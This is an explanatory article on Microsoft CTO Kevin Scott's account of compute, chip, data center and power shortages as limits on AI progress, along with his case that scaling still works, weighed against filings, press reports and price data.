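# Kevin Scott on compute, chips and energy as limits on AI progress

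## Kevin Scott's role and his account of the 2023 GPU shortage

Kevin Scott is the chief technology officer of Microsoft, which runs Azure, one of the largest cloud computing businesses, and is a main backer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Since 2023 he has said in a series of interviews that demand for AI hardware exceeds what the industry can build, and that larger models keep getting better. Together, these claims suggest that AI advances about as fast as companies can install hardware, and that a lack of hardware limits it more than a lack of ideas does. This is an inference from Scott's claims, which are narrower and rest largely on what he has seen inside one company.

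Scott was born in 1972 and grew up in rural Virginia. He trained as a computer scientist, specializing in compilers (the programs that turn code into instructions for a chip), and left a doctoral program in 2003 for Google. He later directed engineering at LinkedIn, which Microsoft bought in 2016. Microsoft (2017) announced his appointment as CTO in January 2017. Edwards (2017) reported that he would answer directly to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and oversee projects that cut across the company. One of his first tasks, according to *Microsoft's Tech Chief Talks Artificial Intelligence, Mixed Reality, and Sod Farming* (Vanian, 2019), was to list the technologies that Microsoft's business units used and make the popular ones available to every division. He later helped form the partnership with OpenAI. He still held the post in 2026, when the conferencing company Webex billed him as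 Microsoft's CTO for an event on AI systems.

### What it takes to train and run a model

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. AI companies use GPUs for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters, so that the model predicts the text a little better. Inference runs the finished model for its users. It continues after training ends, for as long as people use the product, and grows with the number of users. Because training and inference can use the same chips, a company with a fixed stock of GPUs has to choose between building its next model and serving the current one. In the industry, "compute" means the available computation and, by extension, the machines that supply it.

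GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, shows why a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) needs thousands of GPUs. It has 175 billion parameters, and training it took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A single GPU of that period, sustaining 30 trillion operations a second, would have needed more than 300 years. Ten thousand of them would need about 12 days if they lost no time coordinating. But the model is too large for one chip. At two bytes each, its parameters alone take up 350 gigabytes, and even the H100, the Nvidia GPU that companies were competing for in 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore split the model and its data across many GPUs, which have to exchange partial results at every step. Slow connections leave chips idle during these exchanges, so ten thousand GPUs scattered over a dozen sites are much less useful for training than the same number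 in one cluster with fast connections.

A GPU passes through several companies before it reaches such a cluster. Nvidia designs the chip, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates it on silicon wafers. The manufacturer then packages the chip by mounting the processor beside stacks of fast memory and wiring them closely together. Server makers build the packages into machines, and the buyer needs a building with enough power and cooling to run them. Output can grow no faster than the slowest of these steps allows. Adding factory lines or data centers takes many months at best, while demand can jump in weeks.

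### Dividing the GPUs

Scott's job is at the far end of that chain, deciding who gets the finished capacity. He explained how he came to do it on No Priors' *Going Full Send on AI* (2023), a podcast interview from May of that year with the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil. When he joined Microsoft, he said, the company was already spending heavily on AI but spreading the money thinly over many projects. Around the same time, language models began to show transfer learning, meaning that a system trained on one body of data could be used for many different tasks. Earlier machine learning had tied each model to a single application, whereas many products can share the cost of building a general model.

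Scott and his colleagues looked for evidence that such models would keep improving. Once they had it, he took over the whole company's GPU budgets and gave chips only to projects with strong evidence that more capital would bring better results.

This is first-hand testimony that people inside Microsoft wanted more GPUs than they got. It is weaker evidence of an industry-wide shortage, because Microsoft's teams were already competing for GPUs years before ChatGPT. Guo recalled a dinner some five years earlier at which Scott had named the spending and distribution of GPUs as his most pressing problem, and he told her it had not become any easier. He also joked about colleagues demanding their GPUs "for the fifth year in a row". Teams that compete for a central budget will ask for more than it holds in almost any year, and in 2018 Microsoft could presumably have bought more chips if it had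 chosen to spend more. By the spring of 2023, however, it could not get all the GPUs it wanted, even with plenty of money.

OpenAI, an outside company, also had a claim on Microsoft's GPUs. Scott gave the No Priors podcast two reasons for the partnership: he wanted demanding outside customers to shape the design of Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI shared his view that AI models were becoming platforms that others would build on. People at Microsoft were divided, and Scott argued in part that even in the worst outcome, the company would have spent its money on computing infrastructure and learned how to build it at very large scale. In 2019, Microsoft started work on what it called its first AI supercomputer. It deployed the system at the end of that year, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it. Microsoft then built larger systems, as well as smaller copies of the same designs for other Azure customers.

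He also pointed to an OpenAI chart showing that the compute used to train leading models rose about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2018. Scott concluded that Microsoft would never have enough compute. He credited Nvidia with better price-performance (more computation for the same money) in each generation of chips, but the improvement was far less than tenfold a year, so most of the growth had to come from buying more chips.

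Despite that planning, Scott did not expect demand to jump as much as it did after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By his account, ChatGPT was a ten-month-old model with some extra training on human feedback and a plain interface, and OpenAI released it partly as practice for the launch of GPT-4. He called the reaction his biggest surprise. Buyers had not ordered for a boom they did not foresee, and a supply chain with long lead times could not make up the difference quickly. A bad forecast can cause such a shortage, so the 2023 shortage does not by itself show a lasting limit on what the industry can make.

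### "Getting better every week"

By September the pressure had eased somewhat. On September 27 Scott appeared at the Code Conference in Dana Point, California, with Nilay Patel, editor of *The Verge*, who had also interviewed him in May for his podcast *Decoder*. According to the transcript Patel published, *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on how AI and art will coexist*, Patel introduced the subject by telling the audience that Scott controls every dollar Microsoft spends on GPUs. Scott replied that others were involved too, and that he was "the one that resolves the hard conflicts."

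Scott said the job had become easier since their last conversation. Demand had been far above what "the whole ecosystem could produce", but supply, though still tight, was "getting better every week". Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Says Its Getting Easier to Buy Nvidia's AI GPUs* presented the remark as news about the market, and other outlets did much the same. Scott was in a good position to know how Microsoft's own deliveries were going, but less so to speak for other companies. He also had a reason to sound optimistic, since Microsoft sells computing and customers who fear a shortage may sign with a competitor. His admission that supply had fallen far short earlier in the year is easier to believe, because it did not help Microsoft commercially.

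Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, gave a gloomier account in the same month. He said the company was short of packaging capacity, not chips. The bottleneck was CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), a process that joins the processor to its memory. Liu said TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and he expected the shortage to ease in around a year and a half. In October, Verdict still described Nvidia's chips as in short supply.

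Both accounts can be true. Microsoft was among Nvidia's largest customers, and its position in the queue could improve week by week while smaller buyers kept waiting. Liu's explanation also implies that the industry knew how to do the packaging but lacked production lines, which it could add with money and about eighteen months. If that had been the only problem, the shortage should have ended around the start of 2025, yet later that year Scott said it had never ended.

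### Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft's own chips

Patel put Nvidia's share of the market at 80% and asked how much Microsoft depended on it. Scott answered that Nvidia's chips provided a substantial fraction of the compute behind Microsoft's main AI work and had been the best option available for several years. He welcomed competition because it would help keep costs down. He said AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, was making "increasingly compelling" products that he expected to matter more in the coming years. TechPowerUp's *Microsoft Tech Chief Prefers Using NVIDIA AI GPUs* (2023), quoting CNBC, reported that AMD's shares rose almost 5% the next day. Scott's remark is weak evidence of how good AMD's chips were, because praising a second supplier also helps a large buyer negotiate with the first.

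The day before, Patel had asked AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, how easily Microsoft could switch, and she had told him to ask Scott. Scott said that developers who reach OpenAI's models through an API, a standard connection between programs, never see the hardware and need not care which company made it. For Microsoft itself, he said, the change was "not trivial". Much of the difficulty lies in software. Most AI programmers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and Scott thought it close to essential for anyone who has to tune many different models. Microsoft had only a few to tune, so it could use tools such as Triton, an open-source project from OpenAI that lets engineers write fast GPU code that depends less on the particular chip. The company needed that flexibility anyway, because it was running several generations of Nvidia hardware side by side.

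Scott said Microsoft had been investing in silicon for years, but he would not confirm leaks about an AI processor. Seven weeks later, *Satya Nadella instructed Microsoft to design its own silicon chip* (Hetzner, 2023) reported that the chip existed and might loosen Nvidia's hold on the market. But AMD's new MI300 chips and Microsoft's Maia 100 both depended on TSMC's advanced packaging, the step that was limiting Nvidia's output. A second or third source of designs could therefore lower the price Microsoft paid without adding much, in the short run, to the number of chips the industry could ship.

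### Software savings and large clusters

Scott said that better methods were also easing the shortage. Microsoft's AI products combined large and small models, using the small ones where they were good enough to save money and reduce delays. He said that OpenAI had cut its developer price for GPT-3.5 by a factor of ten that spring, and that almost all of the reduction came from performance improvements. If the price tracked the cost, the same GPUs could now serve about ten times as many requests, a larger gain than a new packaging plant could have delivered in a few months.

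He did not expect the same of the cost of building the largest models. Patel had asked whether open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would overtake the big ones. Scott replied that the big models were extremely capital-intensive and that even "a whole bunch of breakthroughs on the software" would not make them less so, because training them takes very large hardware clusters. Scattered independent software projects would struggle to reach that scale.

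This remark comes closer than his others from 2023 to ranking compute above ideas, but it is about the cost of building frontier models. A breakthrough could produce a much better model for the same money. Ideas would then determine the pace of progress, even if only companies that could afford the hardware could take part. The argument also suits Microsoft, which owned some of the few clusters that were large enough.

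Microsoft's filings are a useful check on its executives' interviews because securities law requires the company to tell investors about risks. Its annual report for the year to June 2023 listed GPUs, land with building permits and a predictable supply of energy among the things its data centers depend on. Such lists are deliberately broad, so the mention of GPUs doesn't show how severe the shortage was. In his May 2023 conversation with Guo and Gil, Scott said while discussing careers that the country would have to rebuild its whole system of power generation and distribution within their children's lifetimes, and that it would need electricians to do it.

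## Data centers, chips and power in his later statements and Microsoft's record

By 2024 Scott was describing the shortage as one of construction and electricity as well as chips. At a Goldman Sachs investor conference that September, he said that anyone building AI infrastructure has to pour concrete, sign leases, get power in place, solve electrical and cooling problems, put the right silicon in the right places and design the networks, and that "all of these things operate on different timelines" (Microsoft's official transcript, *Goldman Sachs Communacopia + Technology*, 2024).

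Chips lose value in storage if they arrive before the data center is ready, since a better generation follows within a year or two, and a data center waiting for chips costs money without earning any. Microsoft therefore has to commit to land and power years ahead, before anyone knows how much electricity and cooling the chips will need. Scott said the company was making big decisions about things that naturally move slowly, and having to hurry them because the technology was changing so fast.

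Kash Rangan, who interviewed Scott for Goldman, said investors were asking whether companies were building too quickly. Scott said he would like to know too, but that so far demand had "materially outpaced our ability to supply it." By May 2024, he said, GPT-4 cost a twelfth as much to run per token (a word or piece of a word) as at its launch the year before. Microsoft could serve far more requests for the same money, but still could not meet demand.

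Six months later, the investor Harry Stebbings asked him in the 20VC podcast episode *Kevin Scott, CTO @ Microsoft* (2025) what he wished would go faster. According to a Chinese translation, Roger's Note's *微軟首席技術官Kevin Scott談AI世界中價值的流向* (2025), Scott replied that physics limits some things and that Microsoft had been building at full speed since GPT-4 came out. He still wished that builders could pour concrete and utilities could expand the grid more quickly, but he did not mention chips in that answer.

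He was blunter at Italian Tech Week in October 2025. Newsio's *Microsoft wants to mainly use its own AI data center chips* quotes him as saying that "massive crunch" was probably an understatement, and that it had been "almost impossible to build capacity fast enough" since ChatGPT's launch. He said even Microsoft's most ambitious forecasts regularly turned out too low. Investors were by then asking whether the big technology companies, which had committed more than $300 billion to capital spending that year, were inflating a bubble, so a Microsoft executive had good reason to stress strong demand.

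At Cisco's AI Summit in February 2026, an interviewer asked Scott how long the shortage would last. He expected the industry to be "constrained for a while", according to the session transcript, *Systems & AI* (2026). He cited silicon, other hardware, and the difficulty of building data centers and deploying power, and he could not see how supply would get ahead of demand soon. His example of demand was coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision. He said Microsoft's most ambitious teams were spending about $150,000 a year on inference for these agents, though he did not give the size of a team. He added that only a tiny fraction of the world's developers had that kind of access. He also said models could already do much more than people asked of them, so demand for inference could keep growing for some time even if nobody trained a better model.

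### Power at a single site

Scott's colleague Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, has been more specific about electricity. He told the news site Semafor in October 2024 that the largest training runs would outgrow the power that the grid can deliver to one place. He thought it inevitable that companies would spread a run over several data centers, perhaps in different regions. Distance makes this hard, but in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked a new site near Atlanta to one in Wisconsin over a dedicated network so that they could work on the same training jobs. Engineers can thus partly get around the power limit at one site, but doing so requires more fiber and adds complexity.

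Nadella made his remark on the investment podcast BG2 in the autumn of 2025, a few weeks after Scott's in Italy. He said Microsoft risked having chips in inventory that it could not plug in, because it lacked "warm shells", finished buildings with power and cooling ready for servers. The supply of chips was no longer the problem, he said. In 2023, by contrast, Microsoft had been waiting for chips from Nvidia. Nadella's account differs a little from Scott's the following February, which still listed silicon first. The bottleneck may have moved again by then, or Scott may just have been listing everything that takes time.

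The clearest example of Microsoft losing specific capacity because of the grid is from October 2026. Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centers, had planned a site at Loughton in Essex with Microsoft as the main tenant. Ad Valorem's *Microsoft Walked Away From 23,040 GPUs Because the Grid Had No Power* (2026), an investor's note that cites Reuters, describes a 50-megawatt site with 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, due to start in early 2027. The local network operator then told Nscale that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s because it was waiting for upgrades to the national transmission network. Microsoft pulled out. Collins (2026) noted in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* that Microsoft had been the only customer Nscale had announced.

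One British site is not enough to support Ad Valorem's conclusion that grid connections have replaced chips and capital as the limit on computing capacity in every major AI market. Microsoft stressed that its decision concerned "a single site", and 50 megawatts is about a fortieth of the capacity it already devotes to AI chips. A company of its size can look for power elsewhere. But the Loughton site may wait most of a decade for a stronger grid connection, which is longer than any delay Scott had to deal with in 2023. TSMC needed about eighteen months to expand its packaging lines.

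### Why Microsoft wants its own chips

At Italian Tech Week, the moderator asked Scott whether Microsoft planned in the long term to use mainly its own chips in its data centers. "Absolutely," he said, adding that the company was already using a lot of its own silicon. But he also said Microsoft was "not religious" about whose chips it used, and that Nvidia had offered the best price-performance for years.

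He said the reason was control over the whole system. A company that designs the processor together with the network and the cooling can fit all of them to the work it runs. Nvidia has to sell the same chip to thousands of customers with different needs. Microsoft runs a few very large models at enormous volume and knows in detail what they require, so it can leave out what they don't use. It also avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, which has been above 70% of sales in recent years, but takes on the cost of a design team and the risk of a bad chip.

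Custom chips can also help when power is scarce, though they don't shorten the wait for a grid connection. If a site is limited to 50 megawatts, it can do more computation only by doing more per watt, and a chip designed for the workload may make that possible.

In January 2026 Microsoft introduced Maia 200, an inference chip that succeeded its Maia 100 processor of 2023. The company installed the first Maia 200 chips in Iowa and said they delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware in its data centers at the time. At the Cisco summit about a week later, Scott said "the chips are amazing", and in the same answer he described "gigantic fleets" of Nvidia hardware and another fleet of AMD's. He said Microsoft deploys whatever is most cost-efficient at the time. This position is more cautious than "absolutely", because it makes a mostly Microsoft fleet depend on Maia beating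 Nvidia's chips on cost in each generation.

Progress since then is hard to measure from outside. Hess (2026), in *Microsoft's AI buildout*, listed silicon gains and 88 new data centers among the points from Nadella's July earnings call, but neither shows Maia's share of the company's computing. Scott's description in February suggests that Nvidia and AMD still supplied most of that computing.

### The plan for 2032

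In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Microsoft plans to have more than 38 GW of data center capacity by 2032, up from about 12 GW. Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032*, relayed the total in English. The breakdown comes from a Chinese summary by 李, in *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*. Only about 2 GW of today's capacity is for AI chips, and the plan would raise their share to about a third of the total. Another summary, IT之家's *消息称微软计划用时6年将数据中心容量提升超200%* (2026), puts the AI portion in 2032 at 12 to 13 GW. Taking exactly a third of 38 GW gives the following growth rates:

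| | 2026 | 2032 | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 2 GW | 12.7 GW | 6.3 times | 36% |
| Other computing | 10 GW | 25.3 GW | 2.5 times | 17% |
| Total | 12 GW | 38 GW | 3.2 times | 21% |

If "about 2 GW" means anything from 1.5 to 2.5 GW, the annual growth rate for AI capacity is between 31% and 43%. According to both summaries, this starting figure also leaves out capacity rented from "neoclouds", young companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out GPUs. Microsoft's total AI supply is therefore larger than the figure suggests, and may grow at a different rate from the one in the table.

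Computation should grow faster than electricity use, which the gigawatt figures measure, because newer chips do more per watt. The Loughton plan allowed about 2.2 kilowatts for each GPU, including everything around it. At that ratio, 2 GW would run roughly 900,000 GPUs of the same type, and 12.7 GW nearly six million. Even so, 36% a year is far below the tenfold annual growth that Scott had in mind when he concluded that Microsoft would never have enough compute. The tenfold figure described the largest training runs, which can grow faster than a company's total capacity as long as they use only a small part of it.

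More than half of the planned addition, about 15 of 26 GW, is for computing without AI chips. A data center region near Atlanta, for example, will grow from about 300 megawatts this year to more than 1 GW, mainly for ordinary processors (CPUs) from Intel and others. Alistair Speirs, who works on Microsoft's cloud infrastructure, told Bloomberg that new AI tools also use CPUs heavily. An agent that runs programs, searches files and tests code does much of that work on ordinary servers, so some of the shortage that Microsoft attributes to AI is a shortage of those servers.

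Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Microsoft's capital spending reached $145 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. Hess put its revenue for that year at more than $331 billion, so capital spending was about 44% of revenue. But the 38 GW is a plan, and Bloomberg's sources said it could change because server clusters take years to build, and customers' needs or the technology may change in the meantime. Microsoft had already changed its plans once, less than two years earlier.

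### The pause of 2025

In late 2024 Amy Hood, then Microsoft's chief financial officer, decided that the company was spending too fast. Citing people who worked with her, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft CFO’s AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears* (2026) reports that she doubted the company's internal demand projections and "stomped the brakes." The effects became public over the next few months. The Decoder, summarizing an earlier Bloomberg report, listed sites that Microsoft had halted or postponed in Indonesia, Britain, Australia, Illinois, North Dakota and Wisconsin. When it paused a project in Ohio in April, the company told Fortune (2025) that it might "strategically pace our plans" but still meant to spend more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year.

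The most detailed account is *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It estimated that Microsoft had frozen 1.5 GW of its own projects due to open in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft had also stopped signing new leases and withdrawn from more than 2 GW of non-binding agreements, though it kept about 5 GW of binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. According to the report, the frozen sites already had power and all the necessary approvals, so Microsoft had slowed construction there by choice.

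Demand was one consideration in Microsoft's decision to slow some projects. Nadella expected the industry to build too much, and a company that foresees a glut can benefit from waiting and renting the excess capacity at low prices. OpenAI, for which Microsoft had been building on a huge scale, was also turning to Oracle for part of its computing. In Fierce Network's *No, Microsoft isn't abandoning its data center growth plan*, the company said it was matching capacity to the places and kinds of work where customers needed it. Yet in the same remarks Nadella expected to be "a little short" of capacity at the end of the year, and Hood said Microsoft was trying to bring some deliveries forward.

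According to 李's summary of the Bloomberg report, many executives later regretted the pause and saw it as an important cause of the present bottleneck. At about the time Microsoft was leaving building shells unbuilt, Scott told Stebbings that he wished the concrete would go in faster. In October 2025 he said that even the most ambitious forecasts had been too low, but the finance department had thought the projections too high to trust, and a better forecast would not have helped if the company was unwilling to build to it.

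It is harder to say how much of the shortage was due to Microsoft's own decisions. The frozen 1.5 GW equals an eighth of its present capacity, or three quarters of what it now devotes to AI chips, though some of the frozen sites may have been meant for ordinary servers. If those sites had opened on schedule, they would have relieved a good part of the shortage in 2026. They probably would not have ended it, because Microsoft's rivals, not all of which had slowed down, were also struggling to find capacity. The mistake was also hard to undo, because Microsoft could stop a project in a week but had to wait a year or more for the buildings once it saw that demand was growing.

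### Who gets the capacity

In 2026 the shortage forced Microsoft to restrict new cloud subscriptions in important parts of the United States and Europe, and some of the affected customers went to competitors. In July, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Business Insider report in which Microsoft executives said Copilot, the company's AI assistant, received computing capacity before Azure customers did. Meanwhile, the company had raised its cloud sales targets by 30%.

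This is better evidence of a real shortage than anything Scott has said onstage. A company might exaggerate demand to justify its spending, but it does not usually send paying customers to a competitor for that purpose. Because Microsoft ranks Copilot above Azure, the shortage is also worse for outside customers than total capacity would suggest. Scott was already making this kind of choice when he divided GPUs among Microsoft's own teams, but now paying businesses lose out too.

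The record also helps explain an apparent contradiction between two of Scott's remarks. In September 2023 he said the supply of GPUs was "getting better every week", but two years later he said it had been almost impossible to build fast enough since ChatGPT's launch, a period that includes September 2023. The earlier remark was about chip deliveries, while the later one was about finished capacity, which also needs buildings and power. Supply can also improve steadily while the shortfall grows. A company that can meet 80 units of demand out of 100, and two years later 160 out of 220, has doubled its supply, but its shortfall has grown from 20 units to 60.

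But in 2023 Scott also said that his job had become easier, which suggests that the gap was closing then, and his later statement doesn't allow for any such period. He largely explained this himself at the Cisco summit when he said, "I keep thinking we're about to pull out and then demand keeps exploding." He seems to have thought so in September 2023. He has been more accurate about current conditions than about where they were heading, which is a reason to be cautious about his expectation that the shortage will last.

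Nearly all of this evidence concerns serving customers. Coding agents, Copilot and Azure subscriptions all use inference or ordinary cloud computing. A shortage there delays the next frontier model only if the company takes chips away from training to serve customers, and a company that cares about the next model can set a training cluster aside and let customers wait. Scott has said less about training. In a conversation at the startup community South Park Commons, published in December 2025 as *How a 3 Trillion+ Company Thinks About AI*, he recalled a time when every AI startup he heard about wanted to build its own foundation model. He said there was "no capacity in the universe" for a hundred of them each to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one. (The transcript muddles its speaker labels, but the remark is almost certainly his.) That limits how many companies can compete at the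 frontier, but the few that have the hardware could still advance as fast as their ideas allow.

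## His argument that scale still works, and the timing it implies

More hardware speeds up progress at the frontier of AI only if larger models keep getting better. Scott made his fullest case that they do in July 2024, on the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, in which two of the venture capital firm's partners interviewed him. Scaling laws are measured patterns in how models improve predictably as compute, data and model size grow.

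Scott began by saying that many, and maybe most, of the important advances in AI over the previous 20 years had come from some kind of scale, usually more data and more compute together. Transfer learning, which had drawn him to language models, also worked better as the models grew. Google's 2018 paper on BERT, an early language model, convinced him that Microsoft had to move faster.

OpenAI had also forecast what each increase in scale would bring, and had experiments to support its forecasts. Microsoft could therefore treat the next model as a test with a known price, which in 2019 was a billion dollars. Scott said GPT-3 came out "on forecast", and implied that GPT-4 had too. This is the best evidence in his case, because the forecasts came first and could have been wrong. He gave no figures, but the GPT-4 Technical Report says OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure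 of its errors in predicting text, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But customers pay for abilities, and the report says some of those remained hard to predict.

Scott told Sequoia's partners that "we're not at diminishing marginal returns on scale up." At the Goldman Sachs conference that September he added the word "demonstrably", according to Microsoft's transcript. But the only evidence he could give in public was the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He said he could share anything newer only off the record. Two days later OpenAI released a preview of o1, which was probably one of the things he had in mind. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to reason at length before answering. The method used a lot of compute but was also a new idea, so o1 is awkward evidence for scale.

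The interviewer read out a question from Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, who asked whether progress was slowing and whether human-level AI would need something fundamentally different from the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. In his most direct remark about ideas, Scott said he did not see progress about to stall "because we don't have the next idea". He still hoped the transformer would not be the last interesting discovery, and argued that far more efficient designs must be possible because the human brain runs on about 20 watts. (A single H100 chip draws up to 700 watts.)

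That sentence is easy to misread as a claim that ideas no longer matter. His reasoning is clearer in a long internal memo dated February 2025. Scott, in *The Middle Innings of AI*, told colleagues that people who write about the limits of scaling extrapolate from what already exists, and forget that scientists invent ways around obstacles. He compared this with Moore's Law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which would have ended early if the chip companies had stopped inventing when people first pronounced it dead. (The memo appears under his name on a personal website with no account of how it became public, so it is less secure evidence than his interviews.)

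On this view, scaling depends on a steady supply of new ideas, which Scott expects to continue, but he has had trouble getting hardware. In 2023 he told Patel that software breakthroughs would not make frontier models less capital-intensive. That fits with this view, since a company that finds a better method will still want to run it on the largest cluster it can afford.

### A new machine every couple of years

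In Scott's account, frontier AI improves in jumps because the added compute arrives all at once. A company spends several years building a training supercomputer, then researchers tune their software to it and train a model. AI is improving exponentially, he told Sequoia's partners, but "you only get to sample it every couple of years". If the compute behind the largest models grew fourfold a year, for example, a machine two years newer would offer 16 times as much, and the public would see no change for most of those two years. Between jumps, he said at Goldman Sachs, people watch benchmark scores rise slowly and convince themselves that progress is only linear.

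He had made the same point at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, in May 2024, using sea animals instead of figures to show how Microsoft's supercomputers for OpenAI had grown. He compared the first to a shark, the second to an orca, and the third, which was then training a model OpenAI had not yet named, to a blue whale. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, discussed the comparison with him after the keynote, in a conversation published with Stratechery's *An Interview with Satya Nadella About Aligning Microsoft and AI*.

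Some of Microsoft's own teams had spent months tuning GPT-3 until it was a little cheaper and 3% better on some benchmark, and then GPT-4 made the work pointless. Scott advised developers to build products that could switch to the next model when it came out, even if they doubted it would be much better.

The dates fit his timing fairly well up to 2023. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, with gaps of 15 and 34 months that average about two years. But that is only two jumps, and outsiders can't tell from a quiet spell whether a much better model is coming. His argument is a good reason not to declare a plateau too early, but it is not evidence that the next jump will be large.

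It also describes the period since 2024 less well. After o1, the leading companies released markedly better models every few months, without waiting for a new supercomputer each time. Part of the reason may be that, as Scott wrote in his memo, training was shifting toward generating synthetic data and long chains of reasoning, which is inference work. He had told Sequoia's partners that inference hardware is easier to upgrade, because a company can replace some racks instead of starting a new building project. Progress that relies more on inference can therefore come in smaller steps.

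### Where he expects scaling to stop

On the 20VC podcast in March 2025, Stebbings told Scott that many people thought the limits of scaling were close. According to Roger's Note, Scott answered that there probably is a limit, and that at some point returns will diminish and compute will cost so much that making a model slightly smarter is no longer worth the money. The show's newsletter, 20VC (2025), summarized his view as being that we are "nowhere close at the moment" to that point.

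A month earlier, Scott had sounded more worried in the internal Microsoft memo, where he wrote that he saw no obvious technological limit but "a very clear economic limit on the scaling laws." He warned that the money companies had already invested would seem too much unless adoption and revenue grew significantly that year. His concern in the memo was whether previous improvements had paid off. That affects whether the next improvement would be worth buying, the question he discussed with Stebbings, because investors who are unhappy with the last round will not pay for the next.

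Scott's claim that returns are not diminishing can be reconciled with a cost limit. In the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. In that narrow sense, returns have diminished from the start. Scott means that each step has so far brought new abilities worth more than it cost, which can stop being true while the scaling law still holds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 as its largest model yet, may be an example. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 15 times GPT-4o's launch price, and stopped offering them the model that July.

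Data could run short too. When Thompson asked what would cause a scaling wall, if there was one, Scott said that data was "already hard" at the size of some frontier models. His solution was better data, much of it synthetic. A frontier model can write practice programs, and ordinary software can check that the programs run before they go into the training set. In the memo he called people who thought a lack of text would prevent bigger models "apocalyptically wrong", arguing that stronger models produce better training data, which produces stronger models.

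This turns part of the data problem into a compute problem, since a company has to spend GPU time to make the data. It works best where a machine can check the answer. Thompson asked about the many kinds of work where it can't, and Scott replied only with an analogy. He said people become experts by studying a finite set of books and exercises, so a suitable curriculum for models should exist as well. He told Stebbings that nobody could yet say how much a given piece of data improves a model. Companies can test this by training one model with the data and another without it, but he had told Sequoia's partners that such experiments are extremely expensive to do in fine detail.

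He thinks scale won't provide some of what agents need. In his memo, he lists memory, permission to use other systems, and the ability to act in them, and says engineers must build these outside the model. He also thought products lagged far behind models. Only ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had both made full use of frontier models and found a large market, and by February 2025 he knew of no product that fully used o1's reasoning.

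He aimed his warning about a bubble at companies building frontier models that nobody needed. He asked Sequoia's partners how many such models the world could use if they were all about equally good, and conceded that he was biased. He said that "speculative dollars flowing into infrastructure R&D" would probably end the way many earlier infrastructure booms had. He wanted to see plenty of inference, because it would mean that people were using the products. Two months earlier he had told Thompson that having too much compute carried little risk, and that he would spend more if he could. Both statements make sense if Microsoft can find paying customers for its spare capacity and a new model company can't. They also suit Microsoft's interests, because it sells access to models.

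### How much of the saving came from software

Scott said the cost of running GPT-4 fell twelvefold between its launch and May 2024. He credited newer hardware, hand-tuned low-level code and better algorithms, but did not say how much each contributed. As a rough comparison, if newer chips cut the cost threefold, everything else cut it fourfold, since 3 × 4 = 12.

The factor of 3 is a guess based on what he told Sequoia's partners. He said that Nvidia's A100 had offered 3 to 3.5 times the price-performance of its predecessor, the V100, and that the H100 had brought a gain almost as large. In March 2025 he gave Stebbings a lower figure, about 2 per generation with luck, which would leave a factor of 6 for software. Measured in doublings, software accounts for 56% of the saving if the hardware factor is 3, and 72% if it is 2.

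However, the figure probably does not compare GPT-4 with itself. Thompson linked it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that month, and Scott did not correct him. GPT-4o was a newly trained model, and OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* gives its price as half that of GPT-4 Turbo. The other prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come from OpenAI's *Language models*.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Input, relative to GPT-4o | Output, relative to GPT-4o |
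|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 32k version | $60 | $120 | 12 times | 8 times |
| GPT-4, standard | $30 | $60 | 6 times | 4 times |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 | 2 times | 2 times |
| GPT-4o | $5 | $15 | 1 | 1 |

In the price list, GPT-4 was 12 times as expensive as GPT-4o only for input to the 32k version, which could take in longer documents than standard GPT-4. Scott was talking about costs, not prices, so Microsoft may have calculated the number from internal data. But if it came from the price list, he chose the most flattering comparison. Standard GPT-4 was 6 times as expensive as GPT-4o for input, and if chips account for a factor of 3, software and the new model's design together account for only a factor of 2.

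Even so, Scott has consistently given software more of the credit. By his account, a fixed stock of GPUs does more each year mainly because of people's ideas. He told Thompson that methods for training and inference were improving faster than the hardware, the opposite of what he had learned as a student in compiler optimization. Researchers in that field joked about Proebsting's Law: their work doubled the speed of programs every 18 years, while Moore's Law did so about every 18 months. Scott checked the figure in a paper and found that progress was slightly slower, which was one of his reasons for leaving the field.

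### DeepSeek and the falling cost of catching up

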